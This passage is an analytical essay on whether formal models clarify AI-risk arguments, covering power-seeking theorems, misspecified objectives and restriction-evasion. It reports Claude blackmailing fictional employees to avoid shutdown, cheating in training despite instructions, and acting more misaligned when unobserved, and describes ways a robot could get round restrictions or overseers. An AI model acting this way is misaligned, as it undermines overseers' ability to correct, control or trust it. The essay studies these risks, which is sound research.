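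Most of these critics defended mathematics while attacking its misuse. Pfleiderer wrote that economists have no real alternative to simplified models. In his blog post *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, Romer worried that mathiness would provoke a backlash against genuine theory, which he thought could make reasoning uniquely clear and precise. In the paper itself, he wrote that Boldrin and Levine made false claims in words alone, and would have caught the mistake if they had written out a formal argument closely tied to those words.

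Ordinary prose also uses suggestive names, such as Omohundro's "drives". The economist Paul Samuelson thought prose was worse than mathematics for expressing many economic ideas. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* quotes his remark that putting inherently mathematical ideas in narrative form took "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type". McDermott ended his attack on AI researchers by saying that people in other fields would turn out to have faults just as bad.

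Formal work also has an advantage when names mislead, because anyone can replace them and see how much of the argument remains. Changing r to k left the formula for p unchanged. A paragraph of prose stops making sense when "drive" is replaced with "G0034", so readers cannot easily tell how much of the argument depended on the word.

Commenters on Turner's post mostly accepted that the vocabulary could mislead people, but several denied that the case for AI risk depends on it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on controlling AI systems, asked Turner whether Ajeya Cotra was relying on word games when she argued that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning could end up seizing power. Turner thought that Cotra relied heavily on the word "reward", and that without it she would find it harder to justify singling out certain long-term goals that a trained system might pursue. Greenblatt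 disagreed, writing that the argument would stand even if one replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". But he conceded that the suggestive word might make people think the argument is stronger than it is, which is what critics of formalisation allege.

With the neutral wording, Turner and Greenblatt disagree about how systems behave in situations unlike their training. Researchers can investigate that with experiments, but they can't settle it with the formula or its vocabulary.

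Another commenter thought it better to police arguments than language. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, without suggesting that anything inside the machine anticipates the future. If a term leads someone to a wrong conclusion, he argued, a critic should be able to unpack the term and point to the faulty step. Turner answered that he had talked to people and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched their words, so he wasn't inferring confusion from vocabulary alone. That is one researcher's experience, and he didn't say how often it happened. The commenter's test is stricter because it requires finding a specific mistake in an argument, but new researchers may absorb a misleading picture long before anyone writes down an argument to test.

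### What the critics' view predicts

If the critics are right, adding mathematics to an argument should make it more convincing to readers who cannot assess the mathematics, even when it adds nothing to the case. Researchers can test this by giving people the same text with and without symbols. McDermott's and Turner's complaint also implies that readers will find a conclusion less convincing when the terms in its formula have neutral names, even though the derivation is the same. And if chameleons are common, we should expect authors to make stronger claims about the world in their summaries than in their replies to critics.

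Romer expected readers to eventually stop trusting mathematical papers, just as buyers stop trusting used cars when too many turn out to be lemons. He predicted that readers who had wasted enough time on mathiness would ignore any paper containing symbols. Careful theorists would then no longer find their work worth the effort, and only mathiness would remain. This is compatible with the first prediction if the readers who lose trust are specialists who try to follow the mathematics, while everyone else is still impressed. Even so, symbols could make some readers trust an argument less.

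If the critics are right, errors should also last longer in formal work than in prose, because checking takes more effort and fewer people can do it. Romer gave an example from a 2009 paper by Robert Lucas, in which a proof requires the ratio α/γ to be less than 1. The same page states that γ = αγ/(γ + δ), where all three quantities are positive. Dividing both sides by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α is greater than γ and the ratio is greater than 1. Romer thought this was an ordinary oversight and distressingly easy to make, but he was struck that no colleague, reviewer or editor had caught it before publication.

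An addendum now notes the flaw, which a reader can confirm with two lines of algebra. The contradiction in Gödel's axioms lasted much longer, about forty years. These cases show that errors in formal work can escape attention, but they don't test the prediction that such errors do so more often or for longer than errors in prose. Testing it would require a comparable set of prose arguments, whose mistakes are harder to date because people often disagree about whether they are mistakes.

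## The view that it depends on the model

Some researchers think that whether formalisation helps depends on whether the particular model contains the things the argument is about. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, applied this idea to the claim that a powerful AI with a badly specified goal would cause human extinction. They took no position on whether the claim is true. They asked what a formal model would have to contain to be usable for checking the reasoning, and suspected that a model that met all these requirements would be too complicated to analyse.

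### A rocket aimed at the Moon

Kovarik and colleagues explained their method with a story. Alice has built a rocket, pointed it at the Moon, and is sure it will land there. Bob expects it to miss. He argues that the rocket is pointing at the Moon's present position and is too slow to arrive before the Moon moves. They agree to settle the matter with a formal model, but they have to decide which one.

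A realistic model might need mathematics that neither Alice nor Bob knows, or that nobody has invented yet. But they only want to check Bob's argument, and a crude model may be good enough for that. It has to include the direction the rocket is pointing, the Moon's movement, and the time the rocket takes to get there. If Alice used a model with a stationary Moon, she could do every calculation correctly and still not answer Bob's argument.

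A model can also meet all three conditions and still be uninformative, as some rough figures that are not from the paper show. A rocket flying in a straight line at 10 kilometres a second takes nearly 11 hours to cover the 384,000 kilometres to the Moon. The Moon moves about 39,000 kilometres in that time, or eleven times its own width, so Bob is right. But if the model treats the Moon as a single point, a rocket a thousand times faster would also miss. Once the model includes the Moon's width, any rocket faster than about 225 kilometres a second hits it. Kovarik and colleagues therefore described their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. People can use them to rule a model out, but a model that meets them may still lack something important.

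### From a badly specified goal to extinction

The argument they examined builds on Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Their extreme version is that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction. They gave a four-part argument for it, which they thought representative of the existing literature:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define in terms of basic physics.
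2. Without other constraints, an imperfectly specified goal gives an AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also resist, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
4. Restrictions on the AI's actions will fail by default if it is powerful enough, because the world offers many ways around them.

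They illustrated the fourth step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a human to act for it by promising to put them in charge of the Earth. It could build a helper out of its own spare parts, since nobody ordered the helper to stay inside, or it could rub out the chalk. It might also manipulate its overseer in a way nobody had thought of.

The phrase "pursued to the extreme" makes the claim much weaker than a forecast, because someone can accept it and still doubt that any real system will ever optimise that hard. A related post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, separates two claims, either of which could be meant by an ordinary sentence such as "optimising a misspecified goal leads to extinction". The first is that for every misspecified goal, some amount of optimisation is dangerous. The second is that some single amount is dangerous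 for every misspecified goal. If goal 1 became dangerous at one unit of optimisation, goal 2 at two units, and so on without end, the first claim would be true and the second false, because any given amount would still be safe for goals further down the list. A person deciding how powerful an AI to build would need to know something closer to the second claim.

### Conditions on an informative model

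For each step of the argument, Kovarik and colleagues identified something a model must contain to be usable for checking that step. They added a general condition, NC0, that applies to any argument. They avoided descriptive names for the conditions because no name fitted well enough, which is consistent with McDermott's warning about suggestive names.

- **NC0:** Whoever made or chose the model must have been trying mainly to represent the real phenomenon with reasonable accuracy. The rules of chess meet this condition as a model of people playing chess, but not as a model of war between medieval kingdoms.
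- **NC1:** The things people care about must not be basic elements of the model. A model in which the agent can choose between actions called "help" and "harm" fails, because specifying what people want is no longer difficult.
- **NC2:** The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost any part of the environment. Many video games fail because most of the scenery is inert.
- **NC3:** Some outcomes must represent human extinction. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, a player can crash the boat and perhaps kill its captain, but that is not enough.
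- **NC4:** The model must allow at least one way around restrictions. It could contain other agents that respond flexibly, let the agent copy itself, put the restrictions inside the environment where the agent can tamper with them, or behave in ways that the agent's designer does not know about.

The one-line theorem about shutdown fails most of these because it involves only sets of outcomes and a number for each, with no resources to seize and nobody to harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does better because its agent can burn the bits in any region for energy, and burning the region where humans live could represent extinction. But "the human region" is a basic element of the model, and the agent is outside the universe it acts on, so their theorems cannot show whether an AI would get around restrictions.

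The conditions apply equally to reassuring models. If a program simulates an AI whose off switch always works, and the simulated humans always survive, that is no evidence that real off switches will work.

The conditions also depend on the wording of the argument they come from. In an online discussion of *Extinction Risks from AI*, one reader thought literal extinction was an odd outcome to study, because it depends on questions that are very hard to reason about, such as whether aliens would pay an AI for copies of human minds. The reply was that the method works for whichever outcome one chooses. Another reader answered that if "extinction" is meant literally, the list needs a further condition. An AI indifferent to humans might still keep them alive if it expected to meet another AI that would pay for them, so a model without such incentives is like a model with a stationary Moon. That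 possibility is remote, but the objection is a fair use of the method. The reader could make it only because Kovarik and colleagues had written out their conditions.

### Whether anyone could solve such a model

Kovarik and colleagues added a condition, FS, for models that people want to prove things about. It requires that, for each goal of interest, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find strategies close to the best possible and prove that they are. Simple toy problems and some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not, and neither would a perfect simulation of it.

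FS conflicts with the other conditions, NC1 to NC4. A model is easier to solve when it has few parts, the designer knows all its rules and the agent has a short list of possible actions. NC1 to NC4 require a model in which human concepts are built up from something more basic, almost everything can be taken apart, and the agent can recruit allies or surprise its designers. None of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues used to compare these conditions met FS. They concluded that a model meeting every condition might have to be so complex that rigorous analysis would be extremely difficult. The danger could then be real but "invisible" to existing scientific methods.

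Kovarik and colleagues offered this as a possibility and did not prove it. The rocket story suggests one reason for caution, since Alice and Bob might be living before the invention of calculus, and a problem that one generation cannot solve may be routine for the next. FS may also be stricter than necessary, because mathematicians can sometimes prove that every successful strategy has some property without finding any of the strategies. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledged that researchers might split the question into independent parts and study each with a simpler model, and that a model that fails only FS could still be useful for experiments.

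Splitting the question means that somebody has to show that the parts are independent. A study of badly specified goals might assume that restrictions hold, and a study of restrictions might assume that the goal is simple. Neither would cover an AI that gets around a restriction because its designers specified the restriction badly.

### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a good test of these conditions because its model of a badly specified goal is about as simple as such a model can be. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising at once, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. A human gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by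 step to score higher on that objective.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would improve the objective, so the state could not have been final. This is an example of proving something about every successful strategy without finding one, since the proof does not describe how the robot reaches the final state.

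Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that this outcome need not be bad, and their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete objective will bring people down to that level or below if the minimum possible value of some attribute the objective leaves out is low enough.

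A smaller example, which is not theirs, shows how much the outcome depends on the floor. Suppose people value food, *x*, and clean water, *y*, and have 10 units of resources to divide between them, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Their true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either good runs out. The best division is 5 units of each, which gives a utility of 2 ln 5, or about 3.22. But the designers forget about water and tell an AI to maximise ln *x*. The AI moves resources from water to food until *y* reaches its floor.

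| Lowest possible *y* | Final *x* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |

The AI has the same objective in every row and pursues it equally hard. With a floor of 0.01, people have almost no water. With a floor of 2, they are only moderately worse off than with an even division. If they had started with 1 unit of food and 9 of water, they would even gain, with their utility rising from 2.20 to 2.77. So whether leaving out water is catastrophic or only a minor problem depends on the assumed floor, which cannot be derived from the mathematics. The floor depends on whether anything would stop the AI from draining the reservoirs, such as a law, a physical limit or an operator with an off switch, and this is mostly what people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk.

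The shape of the utility function also matters. If true utility were √*x* + √*y*, an even division would give 4.47, and losing all the water would reduce this only to 3.16. This function describes the need for water poorly, but it might suit two kinds of entertainment. Someone also has to specify which level of utility represents a catastrophe, which is another bridge principle.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stated the condition about the floor clearly in the theorem, but in the discussion after it they wrote that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". This cannot be right for any fixed set of floors, because utility is never lower than when every attribute is at its floor. A reader who remembers only the discussion will think the result is stronger than it is, which is similar to what Pfleiderer warned about in how people cite models.

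Their own example is also milder than the phrase suggests, since it ends in a real loss of utility but nothing like extinction. A company ranks posts for its users and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the company optimises a measure based on the first two, total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. When the measure is the sum of those two, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20.

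### Checking the model against the conditions

Kovarik and colleagues credited Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with formalising the intuition that an omission from the objective can be catastrophic, but did not check the model against their own conditions. The model is easy to solve in simple cases, so it does well on FS. It partly meets NC2, because the robot can use up any attribute, although nothing in the model has parts to dismantle. It could meet NC3 if someone treated the minimum value of one attribute as extinction.

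The model fails NC1 because it treats things like "community well-being" as basic quantities. The designers leave them out of the objective, but could include them just by adding them to a list. In the argument for extinction, the difficulty is that nobody knows how to write that list.

NC4 matters most for the solutions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed. In one, the robot keeps every attribute missing from its objective constant, so any improvement in its objective is a real improvement. In another, the human regularly checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. In the example of food and water, the human would tell the robot to increase whichever good is scarcer and change the instruction once the two are equal. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to respond. If the robot can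 waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

The off signal in the model always works. The robot cannot block it, copy itself or persuade anyone to ignore it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that the robot must not interfere with the human's ability to change its objective, but they assumed that it wouldn't. Their theorems about regular supervision are therefore no reply to someone who believes, like Omohundro, that a capable AI would resist being switched off. The theorems do show how valuable supervision would be if it worked, which is a good reason to find out whether it does.

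Whether this formal model is useful depends on the question. It clarifies why leaving something out of an objective can be harmful, and shows that the harm depends on what protects the thing left out. It becomes misleading when someone cites it as proof that a misaligned AI would cause extinction, or that regular supervision would prevent it.

### Theory and observation

Another response is to rely less on theory and more on how actual AI systems behave. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this in his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The usual pessimistic argument, as he described it, applies instrumental convergence to training: AI models that learn to achieve many different goals also learn that power helps with nearly all of them, so they come to seek it in general and eventually take it from humans. Amodei objected that people who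 think this makes disaster inevitable have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof.

Amodei thought the argument rests on several hidden assumptions. One of the most important is that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one coherent, narrow goal. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex, and pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from. His objection resembles the AI researcher Richard Ngo's complaint about theorems on optimal policies, since both men doubt that real systems behave like ideal maximisers. Amodei added that people who don't build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong.

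Amodei's complaint about vague terms and hidden assumptions is partly an argument for formalisation, since Chalmers and others hoped to eliminate both by numbering their premises. But Amodei was also sceptical of predicting AI behaviour from first principles at all, and more careful definitions would not remove that doubt. Turning an argument about single-minded agents into a theorem does not make it more relevant to a system with mixed motives.

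Amodei did think that misaligned AI is a real danger. His more moderate version of the argument is that training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent, coherent and destructive, and that this problem becomes more serious as models become more capable. He said this argument does not require any particular account of how things go wrong, so it avoids the assumption about a single goal. But it also gives critics less to test, because he did not estimate how many such behaviours there would be or how likely any of them is to cause a catastrophe. He runs a company that sells AI systems, and much of his evidence comes from its research, so readers have reason to want outside confirmation.

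Some of that evidence bears directly on the argument about shutdown. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Amodei wrote that models from other major developers often did the same. Researchers can now test for the resistance to being unplugged that Omohundro could only imagine in a robot, and they can vary the conditions that produce it.

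Another experiment used real production training environments, some of which made cheating possible. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, but it cheated anyway. Amodei wrote that Claude then concluded it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. This is evidence for a modest form of the fourth step in the argument for extinction, which is that AI systems do not always follow the restrictions people give them.

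The experiment is much weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over humans. Cheating in a training exercise is very different from seeking power, and Anthropic stopped the other destructive behaviour by changing the instructions to invite Claude to cheat whenever it could. Anthropic's researchers also noticed and corrected what Claude was doing, so the experiment cannot show what would happen with a system capable enough to avoid discovery or defeat the people trying to stop it.

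More observations of the same kind might not fill this gap. Suppose one theory is that AI systems become steadily more dangerous as they become more capable, and another is that they behave much as they do now until they could win a conflict with humans, and then start one. If the two theories make the same predictions about every system that exists today, no observation of those systems can favour one over the other. Amodei himself thought that hidden faults from training were especially likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many more things. He also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of its safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour became more misaligned.

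This supports the reply that people must judge some risks before they can observe them. Kovarik and colleagues noted that we should not run experiments to test whether AI will cause extinction unless we are already confident that it won't. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful systems, which adds to any risk. Some writers also recommend precautions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, if instrumental convergence holds for AI agents, optimising an imperfect objective strongly enough leads to a loss of control, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise.

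The reply is a good reason to theorise, but it doesn't make any particular theory more accurate. If nobody can safely observe whether a floor is 0.01 or 2, then 0.01 remains an assumption in any model that uses it. Researchers can test some steps of an argument but not others. They can already study how people misspecify goals and how AI agents get around restrictions, and use the results to replace assumptions in their models. They cannot run an experiment on the step from extreme disruption to extinction, so they will have to rely on theory there.

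## Power-seeking theorems and the claim they were meant to support

Many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on the claim that capable AI systems will try to gain power. Joseph Carlsmith argues informally in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so AI systems with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it. Power-seeking theorems are attempts to give this reasoning a mathematical basis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best known of them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which a machine learning conference published in 2021. The theorems' main critics accept the proofs but doubt that the results amount to Carlsmith's claim or anything close to it.

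### States, rewards and power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which model repeated choice. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a very patient agent.

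Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and asked what optimal policies would do across many different reward functions. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(R, s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward in s whatever it does. E is the average over the chosen distribution of reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

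For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop, where it picks one of three jobs and does it forever. The reward for each state is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the off state the robot has no choices, so its POWER is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. In the workshop it can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. Entering the workshop therefore counts as seeking power, although the model contains nobody else for the robot to have power over.

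### The theorems and the meaning of "most"

Suppose the robot's reward depends only on which end state it reaches, and the four end states (off and the three jobs) have distinct rewards, say 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown is best in the 6 that give the off state the highest reward, and staying on is best in the other 18, or three-quarters of the total.

Turner and colleagues count in the same way. They take a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions, and consider every way of shuffling which state gets which reward. They write f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g if, whichever function or distribution they start with, at least as many shuffles make f larger than g as make it smaller. The two counts can be equal, so "most" may mean only half. If the workshop offered just one job, for example, shutdown would be best in half the assignments.

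To compare the agent's options in different states, they define F(s) as a set of records, one for each policy. Each record lists how often the agent would visit each state if it started from s, with later visits discounted. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if we can swap the labels of some pairs of states and then find every record from F(s′) in F(s). The two main results are:

1. **States with more options tend to have more power.** If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ).
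2. **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that some optimal policy takes action a in state s. If the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′, and the agent can reach the states in question only by taking a or a′, then P(s, a, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, a′, γ).

The proofs swap the rewards of matching states. If a reward function makes the action with fewer options strictly better, the swap makes the action with more options strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. A corollary is that an agent maximising its long-run average reward tends not to end up in any particular state that it could stay in forever, provided there are others it could stay in. The agent can never leave the off state once it enters, so it tends to avoid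 being shut down.

### Early corrections and technical limits

Turner had hoped to prove something stronger, that agents seek out whichever future states give them the most power. The researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed that he had misinterpreted one of his theorems. He explained the problem in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* with an example Shah had suggested. Someone can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still lets them attend college afterwards. Trade school gives them more power, because it leaves all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, they should go straight to college two times out of three.

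The published paper includes an environment with this structure. One action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The paper's title is therefore false as a general statement about its own definitions, and an appendix includes a warning against assuming that optimal policies must seek POWER. Turner knew of no mistake in his proofs, but he softened his claims about what they implied. Without a definition of power, he and Shah might have argued for a long time about whether a sensible person "seeks power" by going to college.

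A critic on an online forum later complained that the paper and related posts did not reasonably explain how limited the theorems were. He listed several limits:

- The theorems generally do not apply in stochastic environments, where actions have chance outcomes.
- They may fail if the agent can go round in cycles, other than by staying put in a terminal state.
- They do not apply in a state from which the agent can take a reversible action.
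- They also fail in states where only one action, which does not seek power, gives access to a cycle of a certain length.

He added that readers had to understand about 20 definitions, each building on others, to see what the theorems proved, and that probably very few people did.

Turner and colleagues wrote that their theorems apply to stochastic environments, but that irregular chance events can make the symmetry that one theorem requires hard to satisfy. They called the conditions for the two results above "hard-to-satisfy". The paper mentioned some of these limits, but a reader could easily conclude that chance outcomes posed no difficulty.

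The theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown better than one about accumulating resources, because the second theorem compares actions that commit the agent to one region or another. An agent that can go back and choose again has not committed itself. Shutdown does commit the agent, provided nobody turns the system back on. Acquiring resources fits the theorem less well, because an agent can usually spend money or give it away later.

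### From useful to catastrophic

Even a theorem about resources would not get all the way to catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad, who had already criticised the singularity hypothesis, laid out the missing steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguished three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
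- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power in an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's standard statement of instrumental convergence goes from the first claim to the second with the word "implying". Thorstad objected that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is stronger still, and Thorstad says that he is happy to be paid every month but finds the prospect of world domination rather unappealing.

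Thorstad accused Turner and colleagues of premise shifting, which means proving one claim when the argument needs another. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues linked them to disempowerment only with a conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad added that power in their sense is compatible with any goal. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

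Turner and colleagues did not prove the claim that matters most for AI risk. Their paper openly labelled it a conjecture, and they admitted that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking policies disempower others.

A better reply is that avoiding shutdown is dangerous in itself. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance matters mainly once a system is already trying to disempower people, because it stops them from turning the system off. But a system with a more ordinary fault also becomes a threat if nobody can correct it, and people who keep trying to switch it off become an obstacle to its goal. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Whether they would depends on how determined the operators are and whether the system has easier options, such as copying itself elsewhere, and the model includes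 neither factor.

Thorstad also raised what he called the wise fool problem in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argued that the theorists assume an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but model it with simple forms of reinforcement learning that cannot account for human thought. This is one of his weaker objections to Turner and colleagues, because an optimal policy describes what an agent does, not how it thinks. Their model also allows for moral agents, since a reward function can assign the highest reward to a state in which people flourish. But the theorems give that reward function no more weight than any of its shuffles, and Thorstad's other two charges in 2026 are about this way of counting.

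### Dreamland

Suppose the robot's designers replace the off state with five harmless end states, in which the robot counts sheep in five different ways. Together with the robot's three jobs, that makes eight end states. If they have eight distinct rewards, a harmless state gets the highest one in 25,200 of the 40,320 possible assignments, or 5 out of 8. Most assignments now favour a harmless state, even though the three jobs have not changed.

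This is a small version of Thorstad's "Dreamland", a network of harmless, interconnected states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the second theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. The agent can also have high POWER there. By the paper's definition, a robot that can only ever count sheep, but can move freely between the five ways of doing so, is more powerful than one in the workshop that is free to choose between three jobs. Its POWER is 5/6, compared with 3/4 in the workshop.

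Thorstad used Dreamland to argue that the threat described in the theorems is not durable, meaning that developers could easily fix it. He presented defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept the result, developers can make AI systems safe by teaching them about Dreamland. If they say instead that an intelligent agent would treat all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, they give up the theorems' method of counting, which made shutdown look unlikely.

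Even if we accept the result, it is less comforting than it sounds. Nobody would buy a robot that entered Dreamland instead of working, so developers would keep training it until it preferred to work. Most shuffles would favour Dreamland, but developers would deploy robots with rewards from the minority that do not. However, this reply also counts against the original theorems. If developers can select against robots that enter Dreamland, they may also be able to select against robots that resist shutdown, and we cannot tell which is harder by counting the shuffles on each side.

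A defender could respond to the other half of the dilemma by counting rewards differently. If the robot is indifferent between the five ways of counting sheep, they should always share one reward. That leaves four distinct rewards, and a harmless state is best in 1 of 4 assignments, just as shutdown was. This seems a reasonable repair, because most goals people would give a robot concern the outside world, where three jobs can differ in ways that matter. But if the robot were nearly indifferent between the jobs, they would also share a reward, and a harmless state would be best in 1 of 2 assignments.

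So the answer can be 5 in 8, 1 in 4 or 1 in 2, depending on which differences we expect an agent to care about, and we have to decide that before applying the theorem. Counting arguments about scheming raise the same problem. Dreamland is unlikely to be a practical safety measure, but it is a strong objection to treating these fractions as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

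### Other goals the agent might have had

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards is "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on other arrangements of the same numbers. His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery attractive. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the possible arrangements favour a crime. But that fraction depends on how many crimes we list, which has almost nothing to do with how likely he was to grow up wanting to commit one.

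Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. They also noted that designers try to specify good reward functions, but may find it hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added training to the model. They considered all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Then they put the agent in a new situation where it could shut down or carry on, and from which it could not reach any of the states it had seen in training.

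Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent has never seen, so Krakovna and Kramar could shuffle those rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best for a sufficiently patient agent, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state to which the agent can keep returning. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one such state makes avoiding shutdown better, since the agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly. If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that avoid it. Therefore at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training avoid shutdown, which is 75 per cent for n = 3 and 99 per cent for n = 99.

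The result also depends on how the model represents shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent collects the off state's reward forever, but in Krakovna and Kramar's it collects that reward only once. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this reduces the number of assignments in which a patient robot chooses shutdown from 6 out of 24 to none, because any job it can do forever eventually earns more than a single reward of 4. It is unclear from either model what it would mean for a real system to be rewarded while it is off.

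Krakovna and Kramar took Thorstad's kind of objection seriously before he published it, but they kept the assumption he disputes. They assumed that training picks a goal at random from the set of goals compatible with it, and listed this among the simplifications they hoped others would relax. Under this assumption, nothing the agent has learned about familiar states affects how it values new ones. Similarly, a person who had learned not to rob people in one city would have learned nothing about whether to rob them in another.

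Their own example comes from the video game *CoinRun*, in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This shows that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined and that the agent may learn the wrong one. But "reach the end" is a natural goal to learn from those levels, and randomly shuffling rewards over unseen states would rarely produce anything so simple.

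Thorstad thinks that capable agents trained on large amounts of human text will probably learn enough morality to avoid disaster. His evidence is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but not that a similar system would reject one while pursuing a goal of its own. Claude can presumably recognise that blackmail is wrong, but it sometimes used blackmail in Anthropic's shutdown experiment.

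### Reasoning from optimal policies

Richard Ngo raised a different objection, that the theorems describe optimal policies. In an online exchange with Turner, he asked what the optimal policy for a human would be. It would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproducing, and a person with it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Describing that policy does not help predict what actual people do. Ngo compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which differs from skill even though it gives the same answers in very simple cases. He added that a neural network trained from scratch on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

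Turner defended simplified models, arguing that it is better to start with a spherical cow and then ask which details to add than to refuse to think about spherical cows. Ngo answered that studying some simplified models leaves people understanding the real thing less well than before, and that Turner had given no reason to think his model was one of the useful ones. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game *StarCraft*, but could confidently say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

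He agreed with much of the informal claim but thought optimal policies were a poor way to study it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues that systems with broad misaligned goals will tend to seek power and could become a significant threat to humanity.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen to him was "a serious error". He still found the theorems interesting as statements about goals that a system represents internally and plans around, but not as statements about optimal policies for a reward function. He also wrote that the 2021 paper had mistakenly assumed that a trained system aims at reward, an assumption he criticises elsewhere. He remained proud of the paper but added disclaimers to it.

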